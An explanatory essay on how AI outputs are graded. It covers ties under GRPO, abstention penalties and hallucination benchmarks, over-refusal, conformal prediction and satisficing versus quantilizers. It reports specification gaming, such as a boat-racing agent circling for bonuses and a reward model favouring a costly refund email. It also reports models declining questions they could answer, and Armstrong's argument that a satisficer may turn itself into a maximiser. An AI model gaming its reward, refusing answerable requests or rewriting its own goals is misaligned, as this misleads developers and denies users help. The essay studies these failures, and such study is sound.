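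On this scale, eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. The newest was GPT-5.2, so current models may do better. The same physicians and models also ranked the possible diagnoses for each patient. At the end of a case, the two physicians' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. The models' rankings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with the physicians' consensus.

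This test keeps the order of the grades but, unlike the traditional version, doesn't record where the physicians disagreed, because a third physician settles any split. The researchers chose a small panel because emergency physicians' time is scarce, and with only two or three people, the shares used to give partial credit would be very rough anyway.

### When every answer gets the same grade

Bands create ties on purpose, and some training methods learn nothing from a tie. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. A grader scores them, and each answer gets an advantage,

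(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Once a model is good at a task, a yes-or-no grader often gives every answer in a group the same grade. If 90% of a policy's answers are acceptable, all eight answers in a group get the same grade 43% of the time. If 99% are acceptable, the figure is 92%. If a third band splits the 90% into 60% acceptable and 30% good, all eight get the same grade less than 2% of the time, so nearly every prompt contributes to training.

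Equal grades give the policy no signal. This is fine when eight emails are all equally good, because there is nothing to correct and any signal would push the policy towards an arbitrary favourite. It is a problem when all eight are unacceptable, because that is when the policy most needs help. The Rater Feedback Score has this weakness, since a plan just short of earning credit and a plan in the wrong direction both get 4. Scoring by distance always gives the policy a direction to move in, though it may lead away from a perfectly safe path.

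Xu and colleagues report that the driving system Poutine, which was trained with GRPO on the Rater Feedback Score, gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA, whose reward was based on distance. They attribute the difference mainly to the choice of reward. This is plausible, since Poutine was trained on the same measure used to rank it. But the two systems also learned from different data and different written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

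AI judges that grade in whole numbers can give two answers the same grade far more often than you would expect from the length of the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, a judge that gives a 4 to 70% of answers, a 5 to 20% and a 3 to 10% will give tied grades to 54% of random pairs. Judges also differ in how often they use the neutral grade. In the emergency-room test, Claude 4.5 Thinking made 737 non-zero judgements and Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 318, which suggests that Gemini answered "no change" to more than half of the questions.

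Many developers see such ties as a defect. They can remove nearly all of them by using the judge's probabilities instead of the grade it prints. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the answer scores 4.4. Hardly any two answers will tie under this scoring, but GRPO can turn the resulting small differences into strong signals, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap. If seven answers in a group score 8.00 and one scores 8.01, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, just as they would if it had scored 10 and the others 0. A developer who breaks ties this way should at least leave out the division, so that a gap of 0.01 has a correspondingly small effect.

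Scoring rules can penalise ties as well. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems judge research ideas. Every pair in the benchmark has a better idea and a worse one, and a judge earns 1 point for picking the better, 0 for the worse and half a point for a tie. A judge that gives every idea the same grade therefore scores no better on average than one that guesses. This is fair when one idea is better, and for pairs based on peer review the researchers kept only those whose average reviewer scores differed by at least half a point. But unlike the Ties section of RewardBench 2, the benchmark can't reward a judge for recognising that two ideas are equally good.

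### How fine should a scale be?

Part of Xin and colleagues' benchmark sorts papers submitted to machine-learning conferences into four bands, from highest to lowest: papers chosen for a talk or other special attention, other accepted papers, rejected papers with fairly good reviews, and rejected papers with poor reviews. Most existing judges clearly separated the lowest band from the one above it but struggled to tell the better ideas apart. Their fine-grained scores seem to be informative at the bottom of the scale but mostly noise near the top.

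The researchers then trained a reward model on 19,670 pairs of ideas, and it separated the bands more clearly, so at least some of the differences near the top are real and learnable. Even so, its two versions picked the best of four ideas only 41% and 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the best existing judge and 25% for guessing. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 200 examples, people who judged the ideas themselves agreed with the paper-based label on the best idea 84.5% of the time.

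Repeated grading shows how much detail a scale can support. Suppose a judge's grades for the same answer typically vary by half a point, and these errors are random and independent. If one answer is truly a full point better than another, grading each once puts them in the right order about 92% of the time, but only 56% of the time if the true difference is 0.1 points. With a difference that small, a policy that always follows the higher score would be responding almost entirely to chance.

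Rounding the grades would hide that 0.1-point difference, which matters for some purposes. If the judge grades each answer 100 times and the developer averages the results, the order is again right 92% of the time. Averaging over many tasks helps in a similar way, so a leaderboard can benefit from decimals that are useless for comparing two emails. However, averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

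Bands also add noise at their edges. Two nearly identical answers may score 5.9 and 6.1, and a line at 6 would make the first unacceptable and the second acceptable. Partly for this reason, Waymo's formula lowers scores gradually outside its tolerance regions. A plan 10% beyond the region of a path rated 8 still earns about 6.4 from that path. A developer who uses a strict line can have answers close to it graded a second time, which takes much less work than grading everything twice.

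## When should declining to answer count as acceptable?

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. Most tests score it the same as a wrong answer, but someone who asks for the dose of a medicine is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong number. A shop that asks an AI to write an email, however, wants some email, even a clumsy one.

"I don't know" can't simply be added to the acceptable answers for every question, because a model that always declined would then get a perfect score. But giving it no credit encourages guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best answer has probability p of being correct. Guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Under this scoring, a model with no idea of a stranger's birthday should still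 name a date, because it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

The credit for declining therefore has to lie somewhere in between. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining t, answering pays only when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives an equivalent rule. A correct answer still earns 1, declining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

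p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p exceeds t.

When t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. The threshold applies to the probability that an answer is correct, not to its quality. Whether "I don't know" is acceptable therefore depends on the model's chance of being right as well as on the question.

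### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no credit for declining to answer helps hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, persist. Their explanation starts with pretraining, where a model can only memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as most people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

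Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers compare their models on benchmarks, where a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that knows the same facts but declines. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit.

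They want the builders of these benchmarks to add penalties and state them in the instructions, because a separate hallucination test would carry little weight beside all the tests that reward guessing. If the penalty is unstated, each developer has to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one threshold will do badly at another. (The paper prints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

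The argument about scores is sound, but a benchmark score is not a training reward. OpenAI, which employed most of the people who wrote the paper, accepts in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Human raters may be a more direct cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. New benchmark rules would not change that.

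Other researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. That is right if declining doesn't count as an error, but such a program would be of little use. The practical problem is how many correct answers users must give up to avoid wrong ones.

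Penalties also make a faulty test more harmful. When a test rejects a correct answer, the model loses 1 point under ordinary scoring but 4 points at a threshold of 0.75, because it gets −3 instead of 1. Suppose a model is certain that its patch fixes a bug, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the hidden test accepts its return value. Its expected score for submitting the patch is −1, so it should decline even though it has solved the task. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding penalties to SWE-bench, where many tests have this fault. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also argues for giving credit to abstention, but only if the labels are correct.

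### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Stating a penalty only helps if models act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. The prompt stated the threshold and how much credit an abstention would earn. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%.

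The threshold itself had almost no effect on how often the models declined. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of declined questions by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold also made the models decline slightly less often, and some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one.

These failures could mean that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability, for example that a proposed answer was 70% likely to be correct, and asked whether to give it. A model that followed the rule would say yes at a threshold of 50% and no at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04, so they largely ignored the threshold even when they were given the probability.

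Larger models seem to do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a program that declined every question would have.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the method also scored better than the "I abstain" line. But at 0.75, it scored worse than that line when the conversion questions came from a different collection.

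### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions).

This rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In fall 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and more than 50% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort.

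The formula behind the higher figure leaves out every question a model got right, so the figure doesn't mean that most of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of the questions and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, both the highest of any model. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so it often guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

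A low rate can also come from declining too much. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 50%. If it also declines 30 of the questions it would have got right, its rate falls to 20%, though it still makes 10 errors and now gives only 50 correct answers. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

The spread between companies weakens the strongest version of the argument about benchmarks. Google and Anthropic compete on much the same public tests, yet Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort. At its top setting, it ranked just behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). An older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and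 Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. A developer can evidently train a competitive model that seldom guesses, even though benchmarks may well encourage guessing.

Some reported hallucination rates use a different formula. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate first as 4.2% and later as 2%. Such a figure is comparable with the ones above only if it uses the same definition.

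*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) reports correct answers, declines and errors separately, which is clearer than combining them. Epstein, an Australian family doctor, wrote 142 questions about the rules that the country's doctors must follow. One asks whether a clinic may quote patients' praise on its website, and what the maximum fine is. (It may not, and the maximum fine is 60,000 Australian dollars.) The table shows five of the 28 models. The last two columns score the same results with Artificial Analysis' formula and with a penalty of 3 points per error.

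| Model | Correct | Declined | Confident error | Errors among missed questions | Points per question at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 90% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 1.5% | 12.4% | 89% | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% | 62% | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 55% | −0.20 |
| Mistral Small | 53.3% | 0.0% | 46.7% | 100% | −0.87 |

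By Artificial Analysis' formula, GPT-6 Astra Pro looks much worse than Claude Haiku 5.5, but Claude Haiku 5.5 made almost four times as many errors. The separate figures also reveal a difference that accuracy hides. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Small got about the same number of questions right, but Mistral Small never declined and made nearly twice as many errors. (Epstein ran the two Claude models through a different service from the rest, which may have affected how often they declined.)

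Nobody told these models about a penalty, so their negative scores don't show that they ignored one. The prompt also invited them to decline when the Australian rules gave no answer, but not when the models were unsure of the rules. That may be one reason why 24 of the 28 models declined fewer than 5% of the questions.

The official guideline makes no recommendation on five further questions, but the models made one anyway in 82% of their answers. The correct reply to these questions is that the guideline makes no recommendation, and that reply deserves full credit whatever the threshold.

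Epstein's answer key for a question about rheumatic fever was also outdated. It relied on a 2017 source and marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, those models would have scored higher by declining. Epstein later corrected the key.

### Returning a set instead of one answer

A model that is unsure of the exact answer can give a less specific one instead of declining. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model unsure of a birthday could say "sometime in autumn". Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, is a procedure that returns a set of possible answers. It guarantees that these sets contain the true answer with a frequency the developer chooses, such as 80% or 90%.

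Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible diagnosis of a rash, and a developer wants a set of diagnoses that contains the true one at least 80% of the time.

1. Collect n cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. For each case, record the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest, and take the one in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
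4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

With nine cases, the recorded probabilities might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.71, 0.62, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth value, 0.30. For one new patient, the model gives eczema 93%, psoriasis 5% and ringworm 2%, and the set contains only eczema. For another, it gives eczema 38%, psoriasis 32%, ringworm 17%, lichen planus 11% and scabies 2%. This set contains eczema and psoriasis, so the doctor can see that the model is uncertain. If the developer asks for 90% instead of 80%, the cut-off drops to 0.10. The first patient's set stays the same, and the second patient's grows to four diagnoses.

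The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same source as the nine earlier ones. If so, the probability the model gives to the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, and in eight of those places it is at or above the cut-off. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, though poor ones lead to larger sets.

However, the 80% is an average over patients. The set might contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with common conditions and only 40% of those with rare ones. The guarantee also fails if the new patients differ from the earlier ones, just as Moon's conversion did worse on a different collection of questions. The simple cut-off can also return an empty set when the model is most uncertain. If five diagnoses each have a probability of 0.20, none reaches the 0.30 cut-off. Some versions avoid this by adding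 diagnoses from most to least probable until their total probability passes a calibrated level.

A conformal set grows when the model is more uncertain, while the lists that Puri and colleagues trained models to write have a fixed length and include confidence scores, but both can contain wrong answers. When a task has several correct answers, the developer must also decide whether the set should contain all of them or at least one. Open-ended text has no ready list of candidates, so the system has to generate them first, and the set can't contain a correct answer that the model never produced.

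A developer could have the system answer when the set has one member and pass the case to a doctor otherwise. But the 80% is an average over all sets, so sets with one member may be right less often.

### When models decline too much

Over-refusal means declining requests that a model could have handled well. In AI safety, the term usually refers to declining harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. With factual questions, it means declining when the chance of being right is above the threshold for answering.

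One way to detect excessive declining is to make the model answer the questions it declined. If the threshold for answering is 0.75 and the model gets more than 75% of them right, it declined too often. A lower figure doesn't rule this out, because the declined questions may include some that the model knew well and many that it didn't know at all.

When Moon told the small models never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. With the "I abstain" line, they declined 91% of the questions, losing most of the correct answers they could have given. Some of that abstention was justified at a threshold of 0.75, where all 12 models scored below zero without the line and would have done better by always saying "I don't know". But the models declined almost as often at 0.5, where applying the threshold outside the model clearly worked better.

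When a question is ambiguous, asking for clarification may be better than answering or declining. Suppose someone asks who was president, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance that they mean now and a 40% chance that they mean 1984. At a threshold of 0.75, answering for the present day earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and declining earns 0. If the model asks which year they mean, it might then have a 95% chance of being right, which would earn 0.8 points on average. Even if the extra question annoys the person enough to subtract 0.1 points, asking still earns 0.7, more than answering immediately or declining.

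If there is a 97% chance that the user means now, answering at once earns 0.88 points, more than the 0.7 for asking. Asking is also pointless when every reading leads to an acceptable answer. For example, someone who wants the name of any rainbow colour doesn't need to be asked which one. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification, which may help explain why the models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked about ambiguous questions.

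### Who pays when a model declines

Epstein treats confident errors as the main safety measure because a product can pass a declined question to a human, whereas a confident error may go unnoticed. This is a good reason to prefer declines when a human is available. If a clinic asked Claude Haiku 5.5 fifty questions like Epstein's in a day, the model would decline about ten, and staff would have to answer them. But someone at home with no doctor to call would get no answer to the declined questions.

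The scoring rule can include this cost. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, an error costs 3 and declining costs d, answering pays when

p > (3 − d)/4.

For a doctor who can look up the rule in a minute, d is close to 0 and the threshold is about 0.75. For someone with no other source of help, d might be 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. A model whose confidence falls between these thresholds should decline the doctor's question but answer the other person's. A low threshold also makes sense when errors do little harm, such as when software tests will catch a faulty patch before anyone uses it.

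The people who set the threshold often don't bear the consequences. A company may get bad publicity for one harmful answer and none for a thousand unhelpful refusals, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high. Letting the model look things up could often reduce both harmful answers and unhelpful refusals. When Epstein gave models the text of the relevant rule, they corrected 86% of the failures he analysed. With web search instead, the ten models he tested in July got 84% to 95% of the questions right. A product still has to find the right text, but search reduces the need to guess or decline.

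Declining may also harm some groups more than others. If models know less about rare diseases, minority languages or the rules for a small group of patients, a single threshold will make them decline those questions more often. Epstein included 20 questions about the health care of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, for whom many Australian rules differ. The models declined about 2% of these and 3% of the others, so this test showed no sign of the problem. Outdated answers were the greater danger. On one question about a vaccine, all 28 models were wrong and 25 gave the old rule, so declining would have been better for those patients.

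## Is aiming for "good enough" safer than aiming for the best?

A shop that needs an email about a late order can send the first acceptable draft, or it can have a model write ten thousand drafts and pick the one with the highest score. The American social scientist Herbert Simon called the first approach satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best one. He argued in a 1956 article that living things generally choose this way.

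One reason to satisfice is to save effort. Suppose draft quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the best draft so far scores b. One more draft then improves on it by (10 − b)²/20 points on average. If the effort of producing each draft is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, the shop should stop once it has a 9. If that effort falls to the equivalent of 0.0005 points, it should continue until it has a 9.9. On this reading, the shop still wants the best email and stops only because searching takes effort.

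On the other reading, satisficing is a different goal from maximising. The shop wants an email worth at least 9, and once it has one, it has no reason to write more drafts, even if they would take little effort. The difference matters for AI because a machine that satisfices only to save effort will behave more and more like a maximiser as its computing costs fall.

People seem to satisfice even when a computer does the searching. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students had written for two optimisation problems. None of the students coded the exact optimum, even though their grades depended on performance. About three quarters of the programs looked for results that met a threshold and lowered it when the search went badly. In one problem, a search for a low price, a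 few programs used rough cut-offs such as 800 where the exact answer was 789.20. The programs could use unlimited computing, so the students were probably saving their own effort.

### How a search finds the errors in a score

The safety argument for satisficing is that scores contain errors, and a hard enough search will find them. Suppose a reward model scores the shop's drafts. For 999 drafts in 1,000, the score is right and falls between 0 and 10. The remaining one in 1,000 promises the customer a full refund and a free replacement. The reward model gives that draft a 12 because it sounds helpful, but its true value is −50 because it would cost the shop so much. The table shows what happens when a system writes some number of drafts and sends the highest-scoring one.

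| Drafts written | Chance of sending a refund email | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | −27.9 |

A little searching improves the results a lot, but with more searching they become disastrous. The average score keeps rising as searching increases, so a developer who looked only at the score would see steady improvement. Researchers call this over-optimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

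Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists real cases of specification gaming. A program trained to score highly in a boat-racing game drove in small circles to hit the same bonus repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

Some errors are less harmful. If scores are slightly noisy, the top score usually overstates the answer's quality, but the answer is still good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this mild problem tends to appear first, and worse ones only as the search gets stronger. A developer who tests a system with ten drafts per email could easily miss the refund problem, then encounter it when using a thousand.

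In this example, the best number of drafts is about 12. But the developer can work that out only by knowing how common refund emails are and how much they cost, and a developer who knew that could more easily correct the score instead. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation as a matter of principle.

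### What a plain threshold leaves open

When a score is faulty, the safety of a threshold depends on how the system looks for answers that meet it. Suppose the shop's system accepts any email that scores at least 9. If it writes drafts one at a time and sends the first that passes, it sends a refund email only about 1% of the time, and the average true value is 8.9. A system that searched for the highest-scoring email would also meet the threshold, but it would send the refund email. And if the shop raised the threshold to 10.5, only the refund email could pass.

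Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a more general objection about agents that can change themselves or build other agents. His example is an agent whose target is an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, which it meets if, for instance, it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would produce at least as many expected paperclips as any satisficer. So if the agent can reach its target, it can also do so by turning itself into a maximiser, which may be simpler than working out another plan. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximiser unless its designers carefully rule out this change.

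The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is one of the acceptable plans, but not that the agent would choose it. Several commenters on the post pointed out that a satisficer is indifferent among plans that meet its target. One commenter replied with a case where the agent has to become a maximiser to meet its target. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected total at the start is 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, so its expected total is 9, which meets the target.

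An agent that could commit to a whole strategy before the toss would plan to turn down the 9 and would not need to rewrite itself. But Armstrong's main point still holds. The threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent picks, so the agent's safety depends on some further rule.

The exact form of the target matters too. If the target is an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, a gamble with a 1-in-10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips passes, because its expected total is 10. If the designer instead caps each outcome at 9 before averaging, the gamble is almost worthless. But an agent that maximises this capped average is still a maximiser, and Armstrong notes that it might obsessively count its paperclips to become slightly surer that it has enough.

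### Thresholds at the time of answering

Chatbot developers usually care about several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often maximise a weighted sum of the scores for these qualities. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which maximises one score and only requires each of the others to pass a threshold. It acts while the model is writing its answer, so a developer can change the thresholds without retraining.

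For each possible next token z, let Q₁(z) be the helpfulness score that the finished answer would get on average, and Q₂(z) its average harmlessness score. SITAlign looks for the token probabilities π that maximise

average Q₁ − β × KL(π, π_ref), subject to average Q₂ ≥ b.

Here b is the threshold, and the KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from a starting model. The solution is

π(z) ∝ π_ref(z) exp((Q₁(z) + λQ₂(z)) / β).

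The weight on harmlessness, λ, is zero if the answer would pass the threshold without it, and otherwise just large enough for the answer to pass. So SITAlign also maximises a weighted sum, but it recalculates the weight at every token. An exact calculation would be too slow, so it considers only ten candidate tokens, estimates their scores by having a baseline model finish the answer, and uses an approximate formula for λ.

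To choose the threshold b, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model gave the answers harmlessness scores from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers set b to −12. They needed judgements of individual answers because comparisons between answers can't show the score above which answers are usually acceptable.

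The main results come from three 7-billion-parameter models and show how often GPT-4, again the judge, rated an answer at least as good as a baseline model's. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, an earlier method that uses a weighted sum. With a threshold on humour instead, it was about 10% higher. MOD did better on the qualities that had thresholds, so SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness came with some loss of harmlessness or humour.

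Whether that is a good trade depends on the threshold. In these tests, the researchers set it so that answers matched or beat the baseline on the second quality only half the time. Raising the threshold improved harmlessness at first and then had little further effect, while helpfulness fell. This supports the idea that increasing harmlessness beyond some point brings little benefit.

A weakness of the formula is that its "threshold" applies to the average score, not to each answer. Suppose 80% of the possible answers score −5 and 20% score −35. The average is −11, which passes the threshold of −12, even though one answer in five is close to the bottom of the scale. For safety, it would make more sense to limit the share of answers that score below −12.

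A search for helpful answers can also exploit errors in the harmlessness score. The 90% figure describes answers that weren't selected for helpfulness. One of the paper's test prompts asks what tools someone would need to dismember a body, and the most helpful answer is also among the most harmful. SITAlign favours the most helpful answers that pass, so on such prompts it may well favour harmful answers that passed because of errors in the reward model. In the paper's example, it declined the request and suggested asking a funeral director about legal options. But this is only one example, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

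### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule in a 2016 workshop paper. A system that follows it, called a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the emails that the shop's staff might write. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each ordinarily is. If q is 1, it imitates the staff, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to things the staff might do.

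This rule gives a limit on harm that doesn't depend on knowing what the harm is. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so picking only from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. (An action on the boundary gets a smaller increase.) If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then

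Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q for every action.

Now let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of actions, and its expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. If ordinary staff cause a disaster once in a million emails, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 emails. If staff cause one in every 50 emails, the bound doesn't rule out a disaster with every email.

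Applied to the refund example, the rule gives these results:

| q | Chance of sending a refund email | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −50 |

Refund emails have the highest scores, so they are always included, and at q = 0.01 their expected harm is exactly 100 times the ordinary level. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a careful search by a bad criterion might find only rotten apples. The comparison holds only while the heap is large, and at q = 0.001 the heap of emails contains only refunds.

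Picking the best of n drafts has a similar guarantee. If an action ordinarily has probability p, the chance that it appears among n drafts is at most np, so the expected harm is at most n times the ordinary level. The KL penalty has no such fixed limit, because a high enough score can make a rare answer more likely by any factor.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, notes that no other rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. It also answers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If ordinary people almost never hand a task to a powerful maximiser, a quantilizer will seldom do so either, since it can make that choice at most 1/q times as likely. This answer is good for a system that imitates shop staff but weaker for one that imitates AI engineers, because building optimisers is their job.

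### When the guarantee fails

The bound is useful only if ordinary behaviour is reasonably safe, and someone has to find a distribution of behaviour that is safe enough. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of ordinary decisions gain a company 1,000 points and half lose it 1,000. The gains and losses cancel out, but the bound counts only the losses, so the ordinary expected harm is 500 points. The bound could then in theory allow a quantilizer with q = 0.01 an expected harm of 50,000. If its score doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones, the quantilizer may keep the losses and discard the offsetting gains.

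Repeated choices weaken the guarantee much faster. If a trading program makes 20 decisions to buy or sell, each normally with even odds, and one particular sequence would crash the market, ordinary trading produces that sequence about once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each decision always picks the higher-scoring option, so it produces the sequence every time if each step in it has the higher score. Each choice is at most twice as likely as usual, but the whole sequence can be up to 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. A system that quantilized each token of an answer separately would have the same problem.

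The developer could quantilize complete sequences of decisions instead, which would keep the chance of a crash to about one in 500,000. But comparing complete plans takes far more computing, and choosing once from the top half of plans improves the result much less than making twenty separate choices. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the original bound also holds for their total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes this kind of assumption to extend quantilizers to long series of decisions, and shows that finding the right policy is not much harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption fails in the trading example, because the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

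Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the ordinary behaviour. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured only how far it leaned. In another, a small car had to reach a finish line, but its score measured how far to the right it was. The third was a pinball game where a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Programs trained to maximise these scores exploited the errors in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them.

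The quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey points out that the guarantee holds only when the score's errors overstate an action's value. If the score misses benefits as well as harms, a quantilizer may discard actions with hidden benefits, and its losses have no limit. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that met this condition, yet the quantilizers did best at hopping. The quantilizers were also small networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem. The experiments support quantilizing over maximising a bad score, but give only weak evidence that it's better than copying people.

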